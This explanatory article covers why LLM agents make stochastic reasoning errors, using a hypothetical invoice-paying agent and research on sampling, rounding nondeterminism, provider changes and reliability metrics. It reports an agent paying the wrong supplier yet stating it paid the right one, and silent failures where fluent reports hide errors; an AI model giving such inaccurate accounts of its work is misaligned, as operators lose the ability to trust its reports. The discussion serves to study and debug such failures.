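# Stochastic reasoning errors in LLM agents and why they are hard to reproduce and debug

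## What is a stochastic reasoning error in an AI agent?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. In an agent, ordinary software carries out actions the model chooses, such as searching a database or sending a payment, and returns each result to the model, which chooses again until the task ends. A stochastic reasoning error is a wrong inference or choice that the model makes with some probability less than 1, so it may well get exactly the same input right the next time.

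Engineers find these errors hard to deal with because most of their habits come from programs that fail differently. For example, a program that tries to open a missing file stops with an error message, whereas an agent that pays the wrong company usually reports that it has paid the invoice.

### An agent that pays invoices

In a hypothetical example, a firm uses a small agent to pay its suppliers. Two of them, Anderson Freight and Andersen Freight, are unrelated companies with separate bank accounts. Today's invoice is from Andersen Freight. A line at the top reads "all amounts in EUR thousands" and the total at the bottom is 48.2, so the firm owes 48,200 euros.

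The model processes the invoice as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In Anthropic's Claude models, a token averages about 3.5 English characters, according to the company's *Glossary*. The model also writes one token at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software that runs the model draws one of them, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is.

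The model's context is everything it receives before it starts writing, including the firm's instructions, the text of the invoice, and the results of earlier actions. An inference step is one call to the model, from the context it receives to the text it returns. The model has no memory between calls (Hugging Face, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, 2026), so the context for every step must include the history of the job.

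The model also cannot pay anyone itself. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model outputs a structured request with the name of a tool and some arguments, ordinary code carries out the operation, and the result appears in the context of the next step. The request is called a tool call, and the ordinary code around the model is called the harness. The harness builds the context, runs the tools and controls when the agent stops. *What makes a harness a harness* (De Macedo, 2026) adds that a harness must contain at least one control that works whether or not the model follows its instructions. In the invoice agent, a spending limit in the payment code would meet this requirement.

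A run is one attempt at the task from start to end, and a trace is the stored record of that run. Here are abridged traces of two runs on the same invoice.

| Inference step | Correct run | Wrong run | What the tool returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read_invoice("2291")` | the same call | success, with the invoice text |
| 2 | `find_supplier("Andersen Freight")` | the same call | success, with two records: S-104 Anderson Freight, S-117 Andersen Freight |
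| 3 | `pay("S-117", 48200)` | `pay("S-104", 48200)` | success in both runs |
| 4 | `mark_paid("2291")` | the same call | success in both runs |
| 5 | "Andersen Freight paid, EUR 48,200." | the same sentence | no tool call |

The two contexts are identical up to the third inference step. The supplier search correctly returned both near matches. The payment tool then checked that the supplier number existed and that the amount was under the limit, and both payments passed. "Success" here means only that the tool carried out the request it received.

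The third step can also go wrong when the model returns the right supplier with the wrong amount. It might return 48.2, as if the line about thousands were absent, or 48,200,000, as if that line read "millions". A sensible spending limit stops only the larger amount.

In the wrong run, the closing sentence is false, and only a supplier number in the run contradicts it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript of a run from its outcome for this reason. An agent can write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. For the invoice, the outcome is which bank account holds the money.

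A silent error is a wrong result that raises no exception or warning. In *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined bug reports for two command-line coding agents and two agent frameworks, and identified 255 bugs that appeared only when the model responded in a particular way. Silent errors were the largest group, with 108 cases. Of the 67 bugs that began with the model ignoring an instruction, 54 were silent because the model's text was fluent and well formed. The sample includes only failures that somebody noticed and reported, so the true share of silent errors is probably higher.

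Tests and monitoring may not help much either. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) analyzes 22 silent failures during eight weeks of one agent system's operation and summarizes what the operators saw: "No detector fired. Every test was green."

### Chance variation, consistent errors and harness faults

Let *p(c)* be the probability that the model's output is wrong given the context *c* at the third step. If *p(c)* is 0.02, one such payment in fifty is wrong on average, and an engineer who repeats the step twenty times has about a two-in-three chance (0.98 to the power of 20) of seeing no mistake. The errors this chance variation produces are the stochastic reasoning errors defined above. The probability depends on the context, so it varies from invoice to invoice. Anthropic makes the same point about whole tasks, noting that an agent might succeed 90% of the time on one and 50% on another.

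A consistent error is one where *p(c)* is close to 1. For example, a model might return 48.2 almost every time for an invoice that puts the note about thousands in small print on its last page. To the accounts department, this can look as erratic as a 2% slip, because most invoices don't have that layout and the agent pays them correctly. But the randomness is in which invoice arrives, and rerunning the same invoice almost always produces the same wrong amount.

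*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests for a similar distinction. The researchers asked models questions at temperature zero, the setting that always takes the most probable token, and for each wrong answer they sampled fifteen more answers with some randomness. If all fifteen meant the same as the first, they classed the error as self-consistent, and otherwise as inconsistent. This cut-off is approximate, because a wrong answer with a probability of 0.9 per draw would still come up all fifteen times in about one of every five tests. A model that gives a different wrong answer every time also counts as inconsistent, even though its probability of error, *p*, is 1.

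Across nine open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, a detector that looks for disagreement among repeated answers scored 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The models dated from 2024 and answered trivia and science questions without tools, so the results are weak evidence about agents now in use. I would still expect any method that relies on disagreement to fail when the answers agree.

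A harness fault is a defect in the ordinary software around the model. For example, the code that converts the PDF to text might drop the top line, so that the context contains "48.2" but no mention of thousands. The model's answer is then a reasonable reading of a damaged document. Or the model might return S-117 and the payment code might look it up in an outdated supplier table. Such faults can look very much like bad reasoning, but *p(c)* is the wrong thing to measure because the step that failed was not an inference step.

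Published classifications of agent failures make some of these distinctions. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), for instance, separates reasoning errors, such as misreading a tool's output, from system execution errors, such as a wrong configuration or a failed connection. Its labels describe what went wrong in a recorded run but not how often the same thing would go wrong again, so a misread tool output could have a *p* of 0.02 or 0.98.

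Suppose that on Monday the firm discovers 48,200 euros in Anderson Freight's account. The error could have come from an unlucky draw in a step that is right 98% of the time, from a step that is wrong 98% of the time, or from a faulty supplier table. If the model was at fault, this single failure shows little more than that *p(c)* was above zero.

If the trace holds the full context and the model's exact output, an engineer can check whether both supplier records reached the model intact and whether the payment code did what the output specified. These checks may expose a harness fault or make one unlikely. They can't show whether the model erred by chance or would make the same error consistently, because the trace contains only one output for that context. To find out, the engineer has to sample the model again from the same context.

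Two runs have the same context only if everything the model reads is identical, including the order of search results. Suppose the engineer reruns Monday's failed task on Tuesday and it succeeds, but the supplier search returns its two records in the opposite order. Tuesday's run tested a different context, so its success doesn't show that Monday's error was a fluke. The model may make that error every time it is given Monday's context.

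Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) write in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that developers may be unable to tell whether a failure reflects a genuine defect, an artifact of sampling, a condition in the environment or some interaction among them. The bug reports support this. In 116 of the 255 cases that Chen and colleagues studied, developers joined the discussion without taking a position on whether the fix belonged in the model or the harness. In another 19, users proposed a change to the harness or complained about it, and developers attributed the problem to the model. In one of these disputes, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had overwritten a user's own edits to a file. The user suggested that the harness check the file's version before applying changes. An OpenAI developer replied that they had tried that, and that the problem needed a solution "at the model level".

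I don't think either side was careless. Bug reports tend to treat what caused an error and where to fix it as one question, but the answers can differ because a harness can often be built to catch a model's mistake.

### What the model step lacks

In the harness's code, a call to the model looks like any other call. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) accurately defines a model as "a callable learned function from context to output", but a model has few of the properties engineers expect from a function.

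By comparison, a short function called as `to_euros(48.2, "thousands")` should return 48200. If it returns 48.2, an engineer can find the line in the source code that ignores the unit. If it has no rule for a unit, it can raise an exception, and the system prints a stack trace, which lists the function calls in progress at that moment, usually with line numbers. The function also returns the same output for the same input, so the engineer can reproduce the failure at will, change the line and confirm that the fix works.

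The model step also has source code, but that code describes how to multiply large arrays of numbers. The model's behaviour comes from those numbers, which were set during training, and no line among them deals with freight companies. There is no stack trace because nothing crashed. The computation completed normally when the model chose S-104, just as it would have if the model had chosen S-117.

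An agent may also behave differently when given the same input twice, because the model samples its output. Setting the temperature to zero does not fully prevent this. Anthropic warns its customers that identical inputs may still produce different outputs at that setting, partly because of how the servers do arithmetic. The difference from ordinary software is one of degree, since programs that depend on timing or on a network also misbehave intermittently. Huo and colleagues liken an agent's unstable test results to the "flaky" tests that programmers already know. But a programmer can usually find and remove the source of a flaky test, whereas randomness is part of how an agent's central component normally works.

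Most firms don't run the model themselves. They send a context over the internet to a provider and get text back. The model is a "black box" to them because they can see what went in and what came out, but not the learned numbers or the intermediate results of the computation.

Many current models also write out long reasoning before the visible answer. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, OpenAI's interface hides the raw text of this reasoning, but customers can request a summary and see how many tokens it used. In OpenAI's sample response, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are hidden reasoning. If the slip from Andersen to Anderson happened in hidden reasoning, the summary might not mention it.

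The probabilities may be unavailable too. In July 2025 Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, listed both the temperature setting and the token log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned) as unsupported for its reasoning models. For the invoice agent, the log-probabilities could have helped show whether S-117 was almost as likely as S-104 or very unlikely. Without them, the customer sees only the supplier number the model produced, and has to estimate *p(c)* by sending the same context many times and counting the results.

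A firm that runs an openly published model on its own machines is better off because it can read every probability and intermediate value, but it still won't find an explicit explanation of why the money went to Anderson.

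## Why can the same input produce different outputs?

Two runs of the invoice agent can differ by design, because the software draws tokens at random. They can also differ unintentionally, because the servers round numbers differently, the provider changes its machines or its model, or a tool returns different data.

### Sampling

At each position in its output, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Engineers call these scores logits, and they can be positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

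*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ* / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ* / *T*)

Here *zᵢ* is the score of token *i*, *T* is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponentials make every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to 1.

Suppose the invoice agent has written `pay("S-` and only three tokens have any real chance of coming next. The token 117 (Andersen Freight) has a score of 4, 104 (Anderson Freight) has 0, and 140, which belongs to no supplier, has −2. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of these scores are 54.60, 1.00 and 0.14, so the probability of 117 is 54.60 / 55.73, or about 98%.

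| Temperature | 117 (correct) | 104 (wrong company) | 140 (no such supplier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.97% | 0.03% | under 0.001% |
| 1 | 98.0% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% |

The software then draws a token. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe this as a lookup on a line from 0 to 1, where each token occupies a stretch as long as its probability and a pseudo-random number selects the token whose stretch it falls in. At a temperature of 1, the agent pays Andersen Freight if the number is 0.50 and Anderson Freight if it is 0.99.

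A formula generates pseudo-random numbers from a starting value called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. To demonstrate this, Hydari and Iqbal provide a script that runs two copies of GPT-2, a small older model, on an ordinary processor with the same seed and a temperature of 0.8. If the software versions match, both copies should write the same text. So a run that uses sampling can still be repeated if the seed and everything else stay fixed.

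Each token becomes part of the context for the next, so one different token changes the probabilities of every token after it. In a chat this may only change the phrasing, but in an agent a few different tokens can make a database query return "pending" records as well as "active" ones.

Lowering the temperature makes the highest-scoring token more likely, whether or not it is correct, so rare errors become rarer but common ones become more consistent. If the scores for 117 and 104 were swapped, the agent would pay the wrong company 98% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 99.97% of the time at 0.5.

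### Rounding at temperature zero

A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so most software instead picks the highest-scoring token, a method called greedy decoding. This would give the same output every time if the scores were always identical, but rounding often makes them differ slightly.

Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of significant digits and an exponent. The order of addition then matters. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post that Horace He wrote for the AI company in September 2025, gives this example, in which 1e20 means 1 followed by twenty zeros:

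- `(0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20` gives 0
- `0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20)` gives 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is too small to change any of the digits the computer stores for 1e20, so it is lost before the subtraction. He also added the same eight numbers, which should sum to exactly zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

Language models usually use much less precise numbers than these, because 16-bit formats save memory and time. The common BF16 format has 7 bits for the fractional part of a number, compared with 23 in the standard 32-bit format, FP32, so the next BF16 number after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and 1.0043 then rounds up to 1.0078. If 0.0016 is added to 1 first, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 rounds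 down to 1 again.

This is usually harmless. In the table above, 117 leads 104 by four points, and rounding won't close a gap of that size. But it can change the output when two candidates are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues compared two runs of a model on the same question and found that they split where "know" and "have" were the top two candidates for the next word. In one run "know" led by 49.75% to 43.91%, and in the other "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Greedy decoding chose a different word in each run, and the rest of each answer followed from that word.

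### Why the load on the server matters

The same additions in the same order always round the same way, so rounding can produce different outputs only if something changes the order.

The calculations that produce a model's output typically don't depend on thread timing, though it is a popular explanation for why outputs vary. A graphics processor (GPU) does thousands of calculations at once, and if it adds up the results in whatever order they finish, the total can vary. Yuan and colleagues give roughly this explanation, which Thinking Machines Lab quotes and disputes. The lab multiplied the same two large matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got exactly the same result each time. GPUs do have an operation, the atomic add, whose result depends on which core finishes first, but models typically don't use it to produce their output.

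He attributes most of the variation to the load on the server instead. A server processes many customers' requests in one batch for efficiency, and the size of the batch changes with traffic. The low-level GPU routines, called kernels, adapt to that size. When a batch is large, a kernel can give each long sum to one core. When it is small, that would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum among several cores and combine the partial totals at the end, which changes the order in which the same numbers are added.

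The server would return the same outputs if it received the same full set of requests. But a customer controls only one request in the batch and can't see the others. If the invoice firm sends an identical context at noon and at midnight, the server may round differently each time. Ordinary inference software lacks batch invariance, the property that a request's numerical result doesn't depend on which other requests the server processes with it.

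Horace He measured the effect by giving Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per reply. The model produced 80 distinct replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd token, 992 replies gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The 992 must have diverged again later, because the other 8 could account for at most 8 of the 80 distinct replies.

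He then replaced the kernels for the three operations that add up long series of numbers with batch-invariant versions, which always add in the same order. Suppose attention, the operation that combines information from earlier tokens, must sum over 1,000 of them. An ordinary kernel might split the sum into four pieces of 250 to suit the number of idle cores. The batch-invariant kernel always uses pieces of 256, with the remaining 232 in a last piece. With these kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical.

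The fix made the server slower. In a separate test with the smaller Qwen3-8B on one GPU, 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds after He improved the attention kernel. Neither deterministic version had been optimized much.

### Does rounding change whether the answer is right?

Queens is part of New York City, so both versions of the Feynman sentence are correct. Yuan and colleagues measured whether such differences affect accuracy. They ran four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding, using all 12 combinations of two GPU types, two GPU counts (two or four), and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32).

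On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, one reasoning model's accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the configurations. The length of the model's answer to each problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. For a non-reasoning model of similar size, the standard deviations were only 1.7 points and 211 tokens. Reasoning models write much longer outputs, and the researchers found that the two most likely next tokens in these outputs are often almost tied, so rounding has more chances to change the rest of the answer.

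The 9-point figure probably overstates the effect of rounding, because each answer on a 30-problem test is worth 3.3 points. On the larger MATH500 benchmark, rounding changed some of the wording in more than 90% of the same model's answers, but the standard deviation of its accuracy was only about 1 point.

In FP32, the reasoning model's scores on AIME didn't vary, and only 2.2% of its MATH500 answers diverged. But FP32 doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues also built LayerCast, a compromise that stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32. It kept divergence below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than full FP32. The researchers didn't test models above 70 billion parameters, and those they tested are small by current standards, so the percentages may not hold for larger models.

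Rounding also affects runs at higher temperatures. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compares token probabilities across GPUs, batch sizes and models, and reports that the effect is negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. A fixed seed therefore doesn't guarantee a repeatable run. The random number drawn may be the same as before, but if rounding has moved the boundary between two tokens past it, the software picks the other token.

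### Changes at the provider

Even with batch-invariant kernels, different GPU types can produce different outputs (*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, 2026). *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026) describes a system in which an open model labels whether a document satisfies a requirement, and every stage is deterministic. Moving the same software and settings to another GPU type changed 30 labels across the same 650 prompts. A second machine with the new GPU type reproduced all the results of the first, so the differences were due to the GPU type and not chance.

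Customers of a hosted model can't see changes to the hardware or software that runs it. In October 2026 Suzuki sent the same requests to Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash five times a day on two consecutive days. Within each day, the model gave each prompt the same label every time. From the first day to the second, the label changed for one prompt on one of Google's two services and for two prompts on the other, although the model's name stayed the same. Nobody outside Google can tell from this whether the hardware, the serving software or the model had changed.

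*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) warns that providers may also replace a model without changing its name. OpenAI has offered a "system fingerprint" with its replies to help customers notice changes. Bugs in the provider's software can also change the output. For example, a compiler bug at Anthropic sometimes excluded the most probable token.

### Tools that return different data

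A seed has no effect outside the model. Hydari and Iqbal note that it can't stop a web page or database row from changing, or a request from timing out. If a colleague adds a third similarly named supplier between two runs, the invoice agent receives a different context at the third step.

Tools can also return different results when their data hasn't changed. Suzuki ran text-recognition software without batch invariance on sixteen documents at a time, and the extracted text changed for 13 of the 42 documents with scanned pages but for none of the 294 with embedded text. In a separate test, he rebuilt a search index from identical data using the default settings of Elasticsearch, a common search engine, and 3 of 33 queries returned different results.

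Two runs can start from the same scanned PDF but give the model different text. An engineer who compares only the PDFs will wrongly blame the model when the outputs differ.

### What is available in late 2026

A firm that serves an open model on its own machines can switch on a deterministic mode. The serving program vLLM has one that works on many NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips, according to its *batch invariance* page. The *Deterministic Inference* documentation for SGLang, another serving program, describes a similar mode that also covers sampling above temperature zero.

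Suzuki tested vLLM's batch-invariant mode with Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, by sending 70 prompts five times each from eight senders at once. All 350 outputs were identical with the mode on, but with it off, the text varied on 58 of the 70 prompts and the label on 5. The mode lengthened the run by 18%.

Other measurements of the slowdown vary widely. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that one request that needed determinism forced its whole batch onto the slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%. Its proposed system generates text at normal speed, then checks it and redoes any part that fails. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the faster kernels and pads the batches so that each calculation always has the same shape, and it achieves 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant inference.

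Even the deterministic modes can produce different outputs for the same input. A server reads long prompts in chunks, and Suzuki found that when eight requests shared a small allowance of tokens per step, more than 110 of 776 outputs changed with batch invariance still on. The way the server divided the prompts depended on which requests were present. *Vosti* (2026) explains more generally that fixed kernels can't compensate for a scheduler or cache that gives them different work.

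Caching is especially relevant to agents because they resend most of their history at every step. Servers often store their calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studies how outputs diverge between cached and uncached prompts when each request runs alone, so other customers' traffic can't be the cause.

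Customers of the large commercial providers have less control, and many can't set the temperature. In Suzuki's tests, both OpenAI models and two of the three Claude models rejected the setting. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* tells developers to remove temperature from their requests, and Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page says the model ignores custom values.

Some services accept a temperature setting but ignore it. OpenRouter passes requests on to many providers, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* warns that a request with a temperature will succeed but the value will have no effect. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) describes the same problem with OpenAI's reasoning models, which return an error if a customer sets the temperature when calling them directly, but not when calling them through OpenRouter. A line in the invoice agent's code that sets the temperature to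 zero may therefore do nothing. Some providers also accept a seed, but describe the result as "best effort".

Suzuki also tested what these customers get by sending 70 prompts to seven commercial models, each through two services. He sent each prompt five times on each of two days, using the most deterministic settings that each model and service accepted. All 14 combinations of model and service returned different text for at least one prompt, and 12 changed at least one label. Within a single day, GPT-6 Astra changed its label on 6 prompts through OpenAI's own service and on 10 through Microsoft's. Claude Opus 5.5 changed its label on 11 prompts through Anthropic's service and cited different passages as evidence on 23.

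One of those prompts asked whether a study of a blood glucose meter had used at least two meters and made at least ten measurements at each glucose level. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 cited a study with ten meters and answered "Satisfied". In another, it cited a different study from the same document, one with two replicates per meter, and answered "Not satisfied". The other three runs that day answered "Cannot determine".

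These results come from a preprint by one author at a company that develops such software, and they don't separate the causes. Eight of the combinations used the provider's default sampling settings, so random sampling may explain much of the variation. When the author reduced reasoning to the minimum on the eight combinations that allowed this, label changes became more common in seven.

### Would deterministic inference solve the problem?

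Thinking Machines Lab argues that engineers should fix nondeterminism rather than accept it on the grounds that models are "probabilistic". This is right for debugging. If the invoice firm ran its own model deterministically and had saved Monday's context, an engineer could reproduce the payment to Anderson Freight at will. The engineer could then remove one supplier record, rerun the step, and know that any difference came from that edit.

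But determinism doesn't prevent errors, and it guarantees the same output only when the context is identical. The next invoice has a different number and date, which change the scores slightly. If 117 and 104 are nearly tied, an irrelevant detail like the date could decide which company gets the money. The firm would see an agent that pays most of Andersen's invoices correctly and a few wrongly, with no obvious pattern, much as it did before.

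Results from greedy decoding can also be misleading. It takes the most probable token at each position, which doesn't always lead to the most probable answer. Suppose an agent's model can begin its reasoning in three ways. One has a probability of 40% and leads to the wrong supplier, and the other two have 30% each and lead to the right one. With sampling, the agent pays the right supplier 60% of the time, but with greedy decoding it pays the wrong one every time. If the 40% opening led to the right supplier and the other two to the wrong one, a test with greedy decoding would show no errors, even though the agent would be wrong 60% of the time with sampling.

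Joshi and colleagues argue against deterministic inference because of this kind of problem. A model defines a distribution of possible outputs, they say, and testing one fixed output per prompt hides most of it. In their experiments, models that looked reliable on a prompt's standard wording often failed when the researchers rephrased or reordered it, and rare dangerous outputs appeared only when they sampled many times. They add that determinism helps attackers, because an exploit that works once will work again. For example, a fraudster could keep using an invoice layout that misled a deterministic agent.

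I think Joshi and colleagues' argument is strong against testing with a single greedy output, but much weaker against deterministic arithmetic. Greedy decoding and deterministic arithmetic are separate choices, and SGLang supports sampling in its deterministic mode. An engineer could run Monday's context with 200 different seeds, count how many runs chose S-104, and then replay any one of them exactly. Joshi and colleagues accept that identical outputs are valuable for debugging and for checking that an update hasn't broken anything. But they want the main goal to be that the frequencies of different outcomes stay stable and the meaning of the answers stays the same across samples.

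Customers of hosted models can't replay a draw like this. They can only repeat the call, and a few repeats reveal little. Suzuki calculates that after five identical replies, the chance of a different reply could still be as high as 45% per run.

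## How much does an agent's behaviour vary when a task is repeated?

A firm cares more about whether the task succeeds than about whether two replies match. The invoice agent can pay the right supplier in two runs even if it words its search differently, and it can also pay the wrong one when the searches are identical. Researchers therefore run an agent several times on each of many tasks and count the successes.

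### Two agents with the same success rate

An agent's performance is usually summarised by pass@1, the average share of attempts that succeed. Suppose two invoice agents both have a pass@1 of 0.8 on the same 100 invoices. Agent A pays the same 80 invoices correctly every time and gets the other 20 wrong every time. Agent B has a 0.8 probability of paying each invoice correctly on every attempt.

The two agents differ in pass^k, the probability that *k* separate attempts at the same task all succeed. For a task with success probability *ρ*, pass^k is *ρ* to the power of *k*, and a benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. Agent A's pass^5 is 0.8, because 80 invoices succeed all five times and the rest always fail. Agent B's is 0.8 to the power of 5, or about 0.33. Any other agent with a pass@1 of 0.8 has a pass^5 between these two values.

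The measure comes from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark in which agents handle simulated customer-service requests (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*). An older measure with a similar name, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Agent B's pass@5 is 0.9997. That number is useful if a test can pick out the successful attempt, as with many programming tasks, but it is little help when a failed attempt can't be undone, such as one that has already sent money.

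Researchers don't know *ρ*, so they estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. They take every group of *k* runs and calculate the share in which all succeeded. If four of five runs succeed, six of the ten pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.6. Squaring the success rate of 0.8 gives 0.64. This method overestimates pass^2 on average because it includes pairs in which the same run is counted twice.

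A single run per invoice can't distinguish Agent A from Agent B, since both get about 80 right. Milletarì and Kundu's framework shows why. They treat a benchmark's tasks as a random sample of the tasks an agent might face, and write the variance of the average success rate as

Var(*p̄*) = *τ*² / *M* + E[*ρ*(1 − *ρ*)] / (*N M*)

where *M* is the number of tasks and *N* the number of runs of each. The quantity *τ*² is the variance of the success probabilities between tasks, and E[*ρ*(1 − *ρ*)] is the average variance between runs of the same task. For Agent A, *τ*² is 0.16 and the variance between runs is zero. For Agent B it is the other way round. With one run per task the total is the same for both agents, and only repetition can show which kind of variation it is.

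Repeating the same tasks more times reduces the uncertainty that comes from chance within each task, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty about how the agent would perform on other tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each and got an average success rate of 0.48. Treating all 400 runs as independent gives a standard error of 0.025, but the correct figure is 0.073, almost three times as large.

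One measure can also change while another barely does. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, before and after extra training on business tasks. The average success rate rose in all five areas they tested, for example from 48% to 62% in banking support. But pass@20 barely changed, which suggests that the training mostly made the model succeed more often at tasks it could already sometimes do. The success rate fell on 28 of the 104 banking tasks, though some of those drops may be noise.

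### How often do results change?

The most direct evidence on recent models comes from Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*. They ran each of eight models five times on each of 50 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks that scripts grade against experts' answers. They sorted the scores into pass, partial and fail, and counted a task as unstable if a model's five runs did not all fall in the same band. They excluded runs that failed because of infrastructure, such as a crashed sandbox. When they reran the grading scripts on the same output, the verdicts did not change, so the variation came from the agents.

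| Model | Unstable tasks, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 (18%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11 (22%) |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 12 (24%) |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 14 (28%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 14 (28%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 19 (38%) |
| Grok 4.7 | 20 (40%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23 (46%) |

The first published results covered five models, which ranged from 18% to 46%. The three that the researchers added later (Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7) fall within that range. The percentages are rough because there were only 50 tasks. For example, the 95% interval for GPT-5.6 Sol is 10% to 31%.

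One task asked the agent to annotate a clinical gene variant. GPT-5.6 Sol got full marks in the benchmark's recorded run, then scored 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0 when the researchers repeated the task. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 1 in the recorded run of another task and 0 in all five repeats. The researchers' rule counts the Gemini task as stable because the repeats agree with each other.

They also ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on a larger set of 87 tasks. It passed 24 of them at least once, but only 12 every time. The 12 tasks it passed only sometimes averaged about two successes in five runs. Its pass@1 was 19%, its pass@5 28% and its pass^5 14%.

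This agent is much more like Agent A than Agent B. If it had the same 19% chance of passing on every task, it would pass fewer than one task in a thousand five times in a row. Most tasks came out nearly the same way each time, and a minority accounted for most of the variation. Sediqin and colleagues attribute 78% of the variance in scores to differences between tasks and 22% to differences between runs of the same task. An engineer who sees a wrong result from such an agent therefore has reason to suspect a consistent error, even though the agent does vary.

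Five runs are still too few to say which tasks are unstable. When Sediqin and colleagues repeated the Sonnet 4.6 experiment on 50 of the 87 tasks, 46% were unstable, compared with 25% on the full set. They had expected about 13 unstable tasks and found 23. That gap is large for chance alone. A change at the provider between the two experiments could have contributed, but the published results don't show whether it did.

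Results varied more on a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench, which grades command-line tasks as pass or fail. The researchers compared five runs per task from the public leaderboard and found that agents passed in some runs and failed in others on 27% to 42% of tasks, depending on the model. Of 180 passes in the earliest runs, 68 were on tasks that the same agent failed at least once in the other four runs. Those 68 include 11 of the 19 passes by GPT-5.6 Sol, the most stable model in the table above. Claude Opus 5.5 varied less than Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench but more on Agents' Last Exam. The harnesses also differed, so a stability figure applies to a particular combination of model, harness and set of tasks.

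### Do more capable models vary less?

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used the 165 tasks in the validation set of GAIA, which covers general assistant work such as searching the web and handling files. They also used 26 of the original 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, leaving out 24 in which an earlier audit had found errors.

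The researchers ran each task five times and defined outcome consistency as the average over tasks of (2*p̂* − 1)², where *p̂* is the share of runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do. An agent that always fails counts as perfectly consistent, because they wanted to measure consistency separately from ability. They also measured how much the mix of actions, their order, and the cost of a run varied.

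Outcome consistency was low for every model, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more from run to run. Agents chose similar types of action each time but performed them in different orders. The temperature was zero for every model that allowed it, so the variation in those models came from other sources, such as the rounding effects described earlier. Agents sampling at a higher temperature would probably vary more.

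The paper's main result is that a broader reliability score improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of releases. The score averages consistency, robustness (for instance to tool failures and reworded instructions), and how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The researchers' announcement of an earlier version, *New Paper*, described "only modest reliability gains" across 14 models. The final version corrects a mistake in the formula for outcome consistency and reaches much the same conclusion.

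More capable models would solve the problem if they reached 100% accuracy, because an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but point out that current agents are far from that level on realistic tasks. Below it, the difference between Agent A and Agent B matters a great deal in practice. A firm can find Agent A's 20 bad invoices, work out what they have in common and send similar ones to a person. It can't do this with Agent B, because next month's errors will be on different invoices.

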